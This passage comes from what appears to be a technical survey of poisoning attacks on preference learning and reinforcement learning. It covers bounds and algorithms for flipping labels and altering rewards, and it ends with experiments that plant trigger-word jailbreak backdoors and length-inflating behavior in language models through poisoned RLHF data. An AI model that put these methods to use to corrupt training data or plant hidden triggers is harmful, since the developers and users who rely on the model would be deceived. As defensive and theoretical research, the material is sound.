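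That is about 3.6 extra poisoned comparisons for each clean one. With a weight of 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer the politer response 78 percent of the time when the difference is 0.64. To make the learner arrive at this weight, the attacker needs 78 poisoned comparisons for every 22 clean ones, plus enough to overcome the penalty. An attacker who only wants politer responses to rank higher needs far fewer. If comparisons can have a size of up to 2, as Nika and colleagues' limits on the features allow, 32 are enough.

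Now suppose that the two responses in every clean pair are equally polite. Then x is 0 for each clean comparison, which adds nothing to the requirement. The attacker again needs 15 poisoned comparisons, however many clean ones the dataset has. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) has a similar result for linear classifiers. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, and the attacker knows this direction, one strong enough poisoned example is guaranteed to plant the backdoor.

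But the count stays at 15 only if the penalty does not grow with the dataset. The learner in the example adds up its losses, so a fixed λ matters less as data accumulate. If it averages them instead, a fixed λ has the same effect as a penalty that grows in proportion to the dataset. With λ = 0.001, the attacker then needs 1,437 poisoned comparisons out of 100,000, or 14,365 out of a million, about 1.4 percent in both cases. Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share can therefore depend on how the developer scales the penalty.

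With no penalty, even a single comparison on an unused feature keeps increasing that feature's weight for as long as training continues, so the final weight depends on when training stops.

### Bounds for RLHF and DPO

Nika and colleagues' attacker wants a particular policy, not a particular weight. In RLHF, the attacker therefore looks for a reward that leads to the target policy. Let ω† be the weights of such a reward, and n̄ the number of clean comparisons. When the policy gives one response per prompt and the learner penalizes it for leaving the reference policy, the number of poisoned comparisons needed is at most

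(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n̄‖ω†‖)/0.2785, rounded up.

For the example with 100 clean comparisons, the bound is 1,451 poisoned comparisons, although 374 are enough. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any clean data. If all 100 clean comparisons had a size of 2 and opposed the target, the attacker would need 1,425 poisoned comparisons.

Without a reference policy, RLHF maximizes only the learned reward, so the target only has to beat every alternative by some margin. The bound depends on this margin and on the number of situations and actions, and it also has a term proportional to n̄.

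For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let d be the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference policy, and ε′ a tolerance for missing the target. Apart from rounding, the attacker needs at least

λ(d − √ε′)²/0.2785 − n̄

poisoned comparisons. The first term is Liu and Zhu's formula, with distance from the reference policy in place of the size of the weights. When there are no clean data, an upper bound of the same form shows that the formula is about right.

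The bound subtracts n̄ because the clean comparisons might all help the attacker. It therefore weakens as the dataset grows, and once n̄ is as large as the first term it becomes trivial, because the attacker always needs at least zero comparisons. With λ = 1 and 100,000 clean comparisons, it is trivial unless d is more than about 167. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that attackers' targets are often very different from the reference policy.

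The upper bounds give a number of poisoned comparisons that is enough, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The lower bound falls as the dataset grows. The theorems therefore do not establish that an attacker has to add a number of comparisons proportional to the dataset's size, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites them as showing this. In the politeness example, the number needed grows with the clean data if they oppose the target, but does not grow if they never involve the feature.

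### Does DPO resist better than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. The number of poisoned comparisons required for DPO is at least this ratio times the number required for RLHF. The ratio rises with d, so the farther the target policy is from the reference policy, the more resistant DPO is to poisoning relative to RLHF.

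Suppose both methods use the same features and the same λ. The reward that produces the target policy then has weights of size βd, where β sets how severely the learner penalizes departures from the reference policy. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and 100 clean comparisons, the ratio exceeds 1 only when d is more than about 21.5. With 100,000 clean comparisons, d must exceed about 20,000. At smaller distances, the theorem does not show which method is harder to attack.

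At very large distances the ratio levels off at 1/β², or 100 when β is 0.1. This is because RLHF penalizes the reward's weights, which are only β times as large as the change in the policy's parameters that DPO penalizes. DPO would lose this advantage if its λ were smaller by a factor of β².

The penalty on DPO's parameters is also an addition, since the standard DPO loss contains β but no separate term with λ. Without that term, the lower bound is vacuous for every target. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes poisoning harder, but weak evidence that DPO as developers normally use it is safer than RLHF.

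### Flipping labels

Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can only flip labels. The target is DPO with log-linear policies and the same penalty that Nika and colleagues use. The study's main observation is that flipping a label has the same effect on the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update, whatever the parameters' current values.

To see why, suppose the current policy implies a 90 percent probability for the recorded label. The comparison then pulls the policy toward that label with a strength of 0.1, the part it has yet to explain. After a flip, it pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9. If the probability were 60 percent, the strengths would be 0.4 and 0.6. The total change is 1 in both cases. For the whole gradient, this means that flipping a comparison always adds the vector

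v = βΔψ,

where Δψ is the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one.

The attacker can therefore work out the effect of every flip before training. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy's parameters. Training on the poisoned data produces the target exactly when the gradient of the poisoned loss is zero there, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose changes to the gradient add up to −g†. If the sum is slightly off, training still ends near the target, because the loss is bowl-shaped. Defenders can also use the effect of each flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which drops the K comparisons whose flips would change the gradient most.

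In the politeness example, each flip replaces a clean comparison with a poisoned one. Removing the clean comparison lowers the requirement by 1, and the poisoned one contributes 0.2785 toward it. With 100 clean comparisons, the attacker has to make up 104, and each flip makes up 1.2785, so the attack takes 82 flips.

| Clean data | Injections for a weight of 2 | Flips for a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
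| None | 15 | Impossible |
| 100 comparisons that oppose the target | 374 | 82 |
| Any number that never involve the feature | 15 | Impossible |

Flipping labels is far more efficient where the clean data conflict with the target, but it can't teach the learner anything about a feature that the data never involve. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker needs pairs that already contain the trigger.

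Yang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of flips. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the difference between two of them has length at most 2, so one flip can move the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. If ‖g†‖ is 5 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 25 flips, or at least 20 if a remaining gradient of length 1 is acceptable.

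Lowering β may not make DPO safer. It weakens each flip, but it also weakens the pull of the clean comparisons, which shrinks part of g†. In the politeness example, where β is effectively 1, ‖g†‖ is 52 and the bound is 26 flips. The attack actually takes 82 flips because the pairs in the dataset have a size of only 0.64, while the bound assumes a size of 2.

### Finding the flips

Choosing vectors that add up to a target is NP-hard in general, even if the sum only has to come close. With a single feature, the task includes the classic problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is weak protection, because a particular dataset may still be easy to attack when the problem is hard in the worst case. Yang and colleagues offer two practical methods for problems of different sizes.

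One of them, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack, at first lets the attacker use each vector any whole number of times. The points the attacker can reach this way form a regular grid called a lattice, and established algorithms can find a lattice point close to a target. The method adds a penalty for every use of a vector, which discourages using one twice and favors small sets of flips. If the penalty is too high, the method uses too few flips and stops short of the target, and Yang and colleagues prove that no single setting works for every dataset. The computation required also grows quickly with the size of the dataset.

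The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack is greedy. It flips the comparison whose vector aligns most closely with the remaining gap, subtracts that vector from the gap, and repeats until the gap is small or the budget runs out. On one problem with 50 comparisons, it found the same flips as the lattice method in about a tenth of a millisecond, compared with 0.69 seconds for the lattice method.

The greedy method can fail when many vectors point in similar directions, because it may pick the wrong one. Yang and colleagues measure this similarity with the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors. If all the vectors have the same length and the smallest successful attack has K flips, the method is certain to find it when μ is below 1/(2K − 1). For a random subset of 401 real comparisons, μ was 0.807, so the guarantee covered only attacks with one flip. For a subset chosen to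 be more varied, μ was 0.263, and the guarantee covered attacks with up to two flips. The method often succeeded well beyond these limits, so they are a poor guide to how many flips it can find in practice.

### Proving that no attack exists

Coherence also appears in a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. If B is the length of the longest vector v, and

‖g†‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)),

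then no set of K or fewer flips can make the target the result of training. The reasoning is that vectors pointing in different directions partly waste their lengths, so their sum is shorter than if they all lined up.

In the earlier case, ‖g†‖ is 5 and β is 0.1, so B is at most 0.2. If some of the vectors line up perfectly, μ is 1 and the certificate rules out attacks with up to 24 flips, the same as the simpler bound. It rules out up to 27 flips when μ is 0.807 and up to 47 when μ is 0.263, so a more varied dataset can be provably harder to attack. But μ depends on the most similar pair of vectors, so two near-duplicate comparisons bring it close to 1 even in a large dataset. A second certificate avoids this weakness by using the spectral norm of all the vectors together, which measures how far they can jointly push in any one direction.

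The certificates hold against every possible method of choosing flips. Their main limitation is that each applies to only one target. A defender has to guess which policy the attacker wants and calculate g† from clean labels, but may have only labels that an attacker has already changed. Ruling out one set of target parameters also doesn't rule out another set that produces equally harmful behavior.

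### A test with a planted attack

Yang and colleagues tested their two methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, with fixed weights to turn each response into 768 features, and trained a log-linear policy on 20,000 comparisons. For the main test, they took 50 comparisons and flipped seven at random. The resulting policy was the attacker's target, and they used each method to find which labels to flip to reach it.

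Both methods found exactly the seven planted flips. Training on the flipped labels produced a policy about 0.224 away from the clean one, measured by the total difference in probabilities. Yang and colleagues report a distance of about 0.012 from the target, roughly a nineteenth as much.

This shows that the methods can recover a successful attack when one exists. It does not show that attackers could reach a target of their own, because Yang and colleagues chose one that seven flips were certain to produce. An arbitrary target would probably be unreachable, since flipping labels on 50 comparisons can move the gradient in at most 50 independent directions in a 768-dimensional space, and only to a finite number of points. The attack also changed 14 percent of the labels, a high poison rate for a real dataset.

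A small distance to the target, such as 0.012, is also not good evidence that a method has found the right flips. The distance hardly changed at settings where the lattice method picked the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues explain that with so few comparisons, different sets of flips can produce similar policies.

### Linear features

All these proofs assume that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features, but training a language model normally changes the features too. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that the amount depends on the current parameters. An attacker could calculate the shifts at the target and choose flips that make the gradient there zero. However, the loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so training might end at different parameters. In RLHF, the shift stays fixed in the first phase if the reward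 is linear, but the second phase can change how it affects the policy.

Some evidence suggests that linear calculations are still useful. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied how to attack with the fewest flips, under the idealized assumption that the attacker can adjust the share of annotators who prefer each response. With fixed features, two sets of flips lead to the same reward whenever their vectors have the same sum. This gives one equation per feature, so a dataset with many more comparisons than features offers many equivalent attacks, and the attacker can choose the one with the fewest flips. In their simulations, this reduced the number of flips once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one.

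Kusaka and colleagues then trained whole language models with DPO, which breaks the assumption of fixed features. They started from an existing attack that flipped 5 percent of the labels to make answers longer, and used the linear calculation to look for a version with fewer flips. This reduced the number of flips by 20 to 30 percent on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8 to 13 percent on one of 73,907. There was no reduction on a dataset of 3,820, which has about as many comparisons as the models have features. This matches the pattern the theory predicts. But on the largest dataset, the attacks with fewer flips were also weaker. For one model, the increase in answer length fell from 55 to 27 percent, so part of the reduction in flips came from weakening the attack.

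Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, when features are fixed, a richer set never reduces the number of poisoned comparisons needed to plant a given reward. This protection may not hold for a language model that learns its own features. In the worst case they consider, the model learns features that suit the attacker, and the minimum number of poisoned comparisons can be much lower than the fixed-feature theory suggests. They consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training.

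### What the attacker knows and can write

The proofs also assume that the attacker knows everything about the learner and the clean data. In the politeness example, an attacker who believes that λ is 1 adds 15 comparisons of size 0.49 to reach a weight of 2. If λ is actually 2, the weight ends up at about 1.27, and reaching 2 would have taken 29 comparisons. An attacker who needs an exact policy has to know details like λ, but one who only wants to make some behavior more likely can make up for not knowing them by adding extra comparisons.

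The injection results also require that the attacker can create pairs with any chosen difference in features. Real text is less flexible, because a writer who makes a response more polite usually changes its length and content too. If the attacker could only produce differences of 0.1 in politeness, the 15 comparisons would become 45, and the attacker would need still more to correct any side effects on other features. The attack in the proof also consists of identical comparisons, which a developer could remove with a simple check for duplicates. Liu and Zhu note that a teacher could require varied examples instead, but they do not calculate how many more comparisons this would take.

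An upper bound proved for an attacker with full knowledge and free choice of pairs may be far too low for a real attacker. A lower bound proved for the same attacker also holds for weaker ones, as long as the learner fits the theory, because they can do nothing that the stronger attacker could not. Yang and colleagues' bound of 25 flips is therefore a minimum for any attacker facing that learner and target. The bound depends on the scale of the features, though, so a defender has to use the vector lengths measured in the actual dataset. In Yang and colleagues' test, where β was 1, the longest vector had a length of about 3.5, while the assumption allows only 2.

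## Proofs and simulations about demonstrations, rewards and adaptive attackers

The proofs about comparisons treat each response as a single choice. A robot or software agent makes many choices in a row, and each one affects the situations it faces later. A poisoned example can therefore change what the learner does in situations that the example didn't include. An attacker who can watch the training can also plan a series of lessons instead of preparing one dataset in advance.

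### The fewest demonstrations that teach a policy

Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, work out how few demonstrations a behavior-cloning learner needs. The learner gives every action a score, which is a weighted sum of the action's features, and takes the action with the highest score. If a teacher demonstrates action a in state s, the learner concludes that a must outscore every alternative b:

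w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0,

where φ lists the features and w the weights. Any weights that satisfy all these conditions are acceptable to the learner, so the teacher has to rule out all those that would lead to a wrong action somewhere.

The example is a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The learner should pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but the teacher needs to show only two. On the first, the best diamond is in slot 1, and slot 6 holds one with one edge fewer. Picking slot 1 shows that one extra edge outweighs a difference of five slots. On the second, two diamonds tie for the most edges, and picking the one on the right shows that a higher slot number is slightly better. The right choice on every other board follows from these two facts.

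The proof does not require the target to be a good policy. An attacker could also use two boards to teach the opposite rule, which picks the slot with the fewest edges and the leftmost in a tie. But the learner must be able to represent the target. No weights produce the rule "pick the best diamond unless it is in slot 3", so no demonstrations can teach it to this learner.

The proof can fail when the data includes honest demonstrations. If even one honest demonstration breaks a tie by picking the rightmost diamond, no weights fit both it and the opposite rule, so the learner has no acceptable policy. A practical learner would tolerate some errors and weigh the demonstrations against each other, so the attacker would again have to outnumber the clean data.

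The attack still works if the target agrees with every honest demonstration. Suppose honest people have demonstrated every board without a tie and no board with one. The attacker then demonstrates one tied board, picking the leftmost diamond. The learner will now pick the leftmost diamond in every tie, which is wrong on 7,824 boards, just over half of the total. One demonstration is enough because the honest ones had already taught the learner that edges matter more than position.

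The teacher sometimes needs more than two demonstrations. In another game that Bharti and colleagues construct, with up to 43 states, the teacher has to demonstrate about half the states. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations is NP-hard. A greedy method comes reasonably close, though, and an attacker can usually supply a few more examples than the minimum.

### The fewest demonstrations that teach a reward

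In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers from a demonstration which rewards would make the demonstrated actions optimal. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The exit is at the top left, the top middle cell is gray, and the rest are white. Each visit to a white cell carries a penalty of c and each visit to the gray cell a penalty of g, with penalties discounted by 10 percent for every step into the future.

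From the top right, the direct route to the exit crosses the gray cell, while a detour through the bottom row takes two more steps. After canceling the costs that both routes share, the detour is better if

g > (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)c ≈ 2.54c.

The learner can therefore infer from a single demonstration of the detour that the gray cell's penalty is at least 2.54 times a white cell's, which is enough to work out the best route from every cell. A demonstration that starts in the bottom middle and avoids the gray cell shows only that g is at least c, so the learner might still cross the gray cell from the top right.

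Finding the fewest demonstrations that rule out every reward leading to a different policy is again a set cover problem. On 20 random grids of 81 cells, Brown and Niekum's greedy method needed an average of 17 state-action pairs, and the learner chose wrongly in fewer than 1 percent of cells. An earlier method stopped after five to eight pairs, and the learner chose wrongly in 19 to 31 percent of cells.

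Suppose the gray cell is really a fragile floor, with g equal to 4c, and an attacker wants the robot to drive over it. The attacker demonstrates the direct route from the top right, which implies that g is at most 2.54c. If every honest demonstration starts in the bottom row, the honest data imply only that g is at least c. These bounds are compatible, so one poisoned demonstration is enough. As in the diamond game, the attacker resolves an ambiguity in the honest data.

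If an honest person has also demonstrated the detour from the top right, a learner that assumes no one makes mistakes can reconcile the two demonstrations only by inferring that g is exactly 2.54c and that both routes are equally good. It would infer the same from one poisoned demonstration and a hundred honest ones. Brown and Niekum's guarantee for their greedy method assumes demonstrations without errors, and that assumption fails when attackers and honest people contribute to the same dataset.

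The learning methods can also allow for errors by assuming that a demonstrator takes better actions with higher probability. For a choice between two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in the routes' values in place of the difference in rewards. The number of demonstrations then matters, as it does with comparisons. To outweigh 90 honest demonstrations of the detour from the top right, the attacker needs more than 90 poisoned ones.

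The attacker also cannot combine behaviors freely. Taking the detour from the top right is best only if g is more than 2.54c, and crossing the gray cell from the bottom middle is best only if g is less than c, so no costs make both best. A behavior-cloning learner with suitable features could copy both.

### Changing the rewards in recorded data

Reinforcement learning can also use records of past experience, each listing a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can change only the rewards. The learner averages the rewards recorded for each action, estimates where each action leads, and computes the best policy.

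To do this, it calculates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action, which is the immediate reward plus a discount factor γ times the value of acting well from the next state on. The attacker needs the target action to have the highest value in every state, by some margin ε.

The smallest example has two states, and the learner can stay where it is or move to the other one. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. With γ = 0.9, always staying is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1. The optimal attack swaps the two rewards.

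| Action in either state | Original reward | Original value | Poisoned reward | Poisoned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Ma and colleagues prove that such an attack exists for any target policy, as long as the learner stores a separate value for every action in every state. For example, the attacker can give every target action a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other action −γε. Target actions are then worth ε and all others 0, whichever states they lead to. The best attack solves a convex problem, which standard software can solve exactly.

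They also tested the attack on two small grids and on a simulated vehicle with 400 records. The vehicle was supposed to drive to one point, and the poisoned data sent it to another. The square root of the sum of squared changes to the vehicle's rewards was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the same calculation on the original rewards. On the grids, the changes were about 12 and 3 percent of the size of the original rewards.

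These percentages make the attacks look easier than they are. The attacker could edit every record, and in the two-state example the attack changed all four. The grid datasets also had only one record for each action in each state. If the two-state dataset had 1,000 copies of each record, the attacker would have to change the rewards by 4,000 in total instead of 4, because the learner uses averages. Editing one copy of each record could still work, but the edited rewards would have to be around 1,000 in size, when normal ones are 0 or 1. An attacker limited to plausible rewards has to edit a fixed share of the records.

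### Beating every policy that differs in one state

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change either the rewards or the transitions (where each action leads). Their learner maximizes its average reward per step, ρ. The attacker wants the target policy π† to have a ρ at least ε higher than that of every other policy.

Checking this directly is impractical. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check those that differ from the target in one state:

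ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π† with action a in state s) + ε, for every state s and every other action a.

With 100 states and two actions, this leaves 100 conditions. They are enough because, if any policy were better than the target, changing the target's action in just one state would also improve it. The proof assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state.

The condition also determines how much a reward has to change. Suppose choosing a different action in one state would raise the average reward by 0.2, and the attacker wants that choice to be worse by a margin of 0.1. If the policy that takes this action spends a quarter of its time in that state, lowering the action's reward by 1.2 (0.3/0.25) is enough. If it spends only 1 percent of its time there, the attacker has to lower the reward by 30. Controlling what a learner does in rare situations can therefore require conspicuous changes to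 the rewards.

Changing transitions is less reliable, because if every state and action earns the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. When an attack is possible, the attacker can make every unwanted action that would otherwise be attractive lead more often to the worst state. Rakhsha and colleagues mention conversation as a natural setting for this kind of attack, because the state is the conversation so far, and the other party's replies help determine the next state.

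Their main simulation had four states and two actions. Reward attacks always succeeded, while transition attacks became impossible for margins above 0.85. Computing a reward attack took about 0.01 seconds. With 100 states, it took less than a second, while the hardest version of the transition attack took 157 seconds. These environments have far fewer states than the number of situations a language model or a real robot encounters.

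### Environments that resist

The claim that reward attacks always succeed depends on the learner storing a separate value for each action. Larger systems estimate values from features, which ties the values of different actions together. Suppose a learner chooses once among three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and estimates each reward as a weighted sum of the features. The third action's estimate is always the average of the other two, so no false rewards can make the learner strictly prefer it to both.

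Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a general test for environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test is whether there are new reward weights that leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and make these actions better than all others by a positive margin. If such weights exist, the attacker can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. If they don't, the cost of any successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no defenses.

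Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated some more realistic environments with linear ones, and found that the environments the test classified as robust were much harder to poison. They caution that the guarantee covers only the linear approximation. A neural network trained in the original environment may not have the same protection, because it can learn features that separate the actions.

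### A teacher who sees the learner's parameters

So far, the attacker has prepared all the data before training. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) study a teacher who sees the learner's parameters before each update and chooses the next example accordingly. The learner takes a step of size η against the gradient g of its loss on that example. With w for its current parameters and w* for the target, the squared distance to the target changes by

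η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩.

The teacher picks the example that minimizes this expression. The first term penalizes examples that move the learner so far that it might overshoot the target, and the second rewards examples that move it toward the target.

For example, suppose a learner fits a slope w, starting at 0, and each example (x, y) changes w by 0.1x(y − wx). The target slope is 1, and x cannot exceed 1. The best strategy for an honest teacher, who labels every example correctly, is to show (1, 1) repeatedly. Each repetition shrinks the gap between w and the target by 10 percent, so the learner is within 0.001 of the target after 66 examples, and every further tenfold improvement takes about 22 more. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows only with log(1/ε) for several common losses, where ε is the permitted error. They describe this as an exponential improvement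 over random examples.

A lying teacher can be much faster. If the learner's slope is 0, the single example (1, 10) moves it to 1. But if the slope is already 0.5, the same example moves it to 1.45, and the teacher should use (1, 5.5) to reach 1. The teacher therefore has to see the current slope to know which example to use.

Clean data can undo the effect of the poisoned example just as quickly. If clean examples at (1, 0) follow it, each removes 10 percent of the remaining slope, so less than half is left after seven. An adaptive attacker can respond with another poisoned example or wait to poison the data until just before training ends. Neither option is available to an attacker who contributes to a dataset that the developer will shuffle.

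Liu and colleagues tested their teachers on artificial data, on pairs of handwritten digits described by 24 features, and on the final layer of a small image classifier. The learner consistently learned faster from a teacher that saw its parameters than from random examples. It learned more slowly from the same examples without the teacher's ordering, so part of the benefit came from the order. They also designed a teacher that sees only the learner's outputs and builds a model of the learner from them. On the digits, learning from this teacher was nearly as fast as learning from the one that saw the parameters. All these teachers were helping the learner toward a correct model, so the tests don't measure how well the method works against a stream of clean data.

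### When small changes to rewards cannot succeed

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes rewards while the learner is collecting them. The learner uses Q-learning, so it updates its estimate of an action's long-run value each time it tries that action. At each step, the attacker can raise or lower the reward by at most Δ.

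A change of Δ at every step can shift a long-run value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can push one action's value up and another's down, and so close a gap of at most twice this size. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best action's value exceeds that of the attacker's preferred action. The attack must eventually fail if

Δ < (1 − γ)G/2,

and Zhang and colleagues prove that some attack succeeds if Δ is above (1 + γ)G/2.

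In the two-state example, G is 1 and γ is 0.9, so the attack is impossible if the attacker's limit is below 0.05 and certainly possible if it is above 0.95. The true threshold is at most about 0.5, because changing both rewards by slightly more than this makes moving better than staying. The theorems don't settle whether the attack is possible between 0.05 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones, since this raises the lower threshold. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. If the attacker can report any reward on the permitted scale, stretching the scale also allows larger changes.

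### Why adaptive attacks can be faster

A fixed attack applies the same change whenever the learner takes a given action in a given state. It can be extremely slow, because the learner has to visit a state before the attacker can teach it anything there. Suppose the learner takes the action it currently thinks best 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random between left and right. If it thinks left is best, it goes right only 5 percent of the time, so the chance of it going right ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion.

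Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack first rewards the learner for traveling to the most distant state where the attacker wants to change the learner's behavior. Once the learner has learned the target action there, the attacker leads it to a closer state, using routes that don't undo the target actions it has already learned. The number of steps before the learner settles on the target behavior grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas their bound for the fixed attack grows exponentially.

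The adaptive attack has stricter requirements, since the attacker must be able to make large changes to the rewards and can target only a few states. With two actions and 10 percent exploration, each additional target state multiplies one term of the bound by 20. The fixed attack is slow largely because the learner explores at random, so the gap between the two attacks might be smaller for a learner that explores more systematically.

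Besides the time an attack takes, the attacker must also consider the cost of changing rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues use a fixed attack that lowers the rewards for unwanted actions and leaves those for target actions unchanged. As the learner comes to prefer the target policy, it takes fewer unwanted actions, so the attacker has less to change. In simulations averaged over 20 runs, the average cost per step fell toward zero. Attacks that also changed the rewards for target actions could have a lower cost when the attacker edited the environment once, before training. Against a learner that was still collecting data, their cost kept accumulating throughout training.

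### Attacking an unknown learner

In Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack, the attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm. The attack relies only on the learner eventually finding the best policy for the rewards it receives. Any competent learner does this, so being good at ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't protect against the attack. A learner that finds this policy faster also lets the attacker stop making changes sooner.

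Later work removed the need to know the environment too. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on a series of learners whose algorithms and environment are unknown at the start, and proves that it performs nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked neural networks trained with several widely used algorithms on standard control tasks, including simulated robots, by changing the rewards in only a small fraction of the training steps. But their goal was to make the learner perform badly, which is easier than teaching it a particular policy because many policies perform badly.

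An attacker who supplies examples for supervised training usually can't rely on the learner correcting toward the target over time, so they have to choose data that works for every learner the developer might plausibly be using. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) studies the equivalent problem for a teacher who must give the same lesson to a whole class. The same calculation applies to an attacker who poisons a public dataset that many developers will use.

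One of their cases is ridge regression, where learners differ in the penalty λ. An attacker who knew that λ was 1 could teach a slope of 1 with the single point (1, 2). Now suppose that λ could be anything from 1 to 2, that x cannot exceed 1, and that every learner must end up within t of the target slope θ. If a slope of zero is not already close enough, the number of examples needed is

(λ_max − λ_min)|θ|/(2t) − (λ_max + λ_min)/2,

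rounded up, and at least one. For a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to 49 examples. If λ could be as high as 3, it would be 98.

The number of examples depends on the spread between the most extreme learners, not on how many learners there are, so a thousand learners with penalties between 1 and 2 are no harder to teach than two learners at those extremes. The poison also becomes less conspicuous as the attacker prepares for more learners. The 49 examples can all be at about (1, 1.03), which is almost on the target line, whereas (1, 2) is far from it.

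An attacker who could send different data to different learners would need fewer examples, but poisoning a single public dataset does not allow this. Zhu, Liu and Lopes show how to divide the class of learners into groups so that one example is enough for each group. For penalties from 1 to 2 and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes 21 examples in total.

These calculations start from an empty dataset. If the dataset already contains 1,000 clean examples at (1, 0), an attacker who adds points at (1, 2) needs about 1,000 of them to bring the slope to 1, whether λ is 1 or 2. Not knowing λ then matters much less than having to outweigh the clean data.

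## Experiments with poisoned preference labels in language models

Most of the proofs don't cover language models, so experiments have to measure how much poisoned data an attack on them requires. Since 2023, several groups have trained language models on comparisons that they deliberately mislabeled. Their results also test the idea that an attacker is a kind of teacher. If that idea is right, carefully chosen comparisons should have more effect than the same number picked at random.

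### A trigger planted by an annotator

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as one of the developer's annotators. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger word at the end, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants the model to behave safely without the trigger but comply with any harmful request that contains it.

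To simulate this, they altered part of a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the more harmless of two answers about 42,500 times. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When trained on clean data, the smaller reward model agreed with the annotators on 73 percent of test pairs. When 212 of the comparisons (0.5 percent) were poisoned, agreement fell to 42.5 percent with the trigger present but stayed at about 74 percent without it, so ordinary tests would not have detected the poisoning.

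Corrupting the language model itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. In the second phase of RLHF, Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The backdoor appeared in the final model only when they poisoned at least 5 percent of the data, or more than 2,100 comparisons. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

One reason for the gap is that 42.5 percent agreement is only a partial reversal. A reward model that had completely reversed its judgments would agree with the annotators about 27 percent of the time, and the poisoned one came close to this only at poisoning rates of about 5 percent. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model's preference for harmful answers grew stronger as the poisoning rate rose. The attacker also has less control in the second phase, because the reward model then scores answers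 that the language model writes itself. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF also generally tolerates bad labels, since honest annotators often disagree.

The 5 percent threshold depends on the setup. At 3 percent, the attack worked, though less strongly, if PPO made two passes through the data instead of one. It also worked at 3 percent when all the poisoned requests were about murder, but the backdoor then had limited effect on other topics. All these results assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, triggers included, in the second phase. With fresh prompts, that phase would never train the model to respond to the trigger.

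### Attackers who can only flip labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHFPoison* that annotators usually cannot add words to a prompt, so their attacker can only flip labels. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more because commercial providers typically charge by length. The attacker also wants the model to remain safe, so that nobody notices the attack.

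Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, starts with the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those where a clean reward model gives both answers similar safety scores, then flips the preference labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length. They applied it to 5 percent of a dataset of 330,000 safety comparisons and used the poisoned dataset to train LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, with RLHF.

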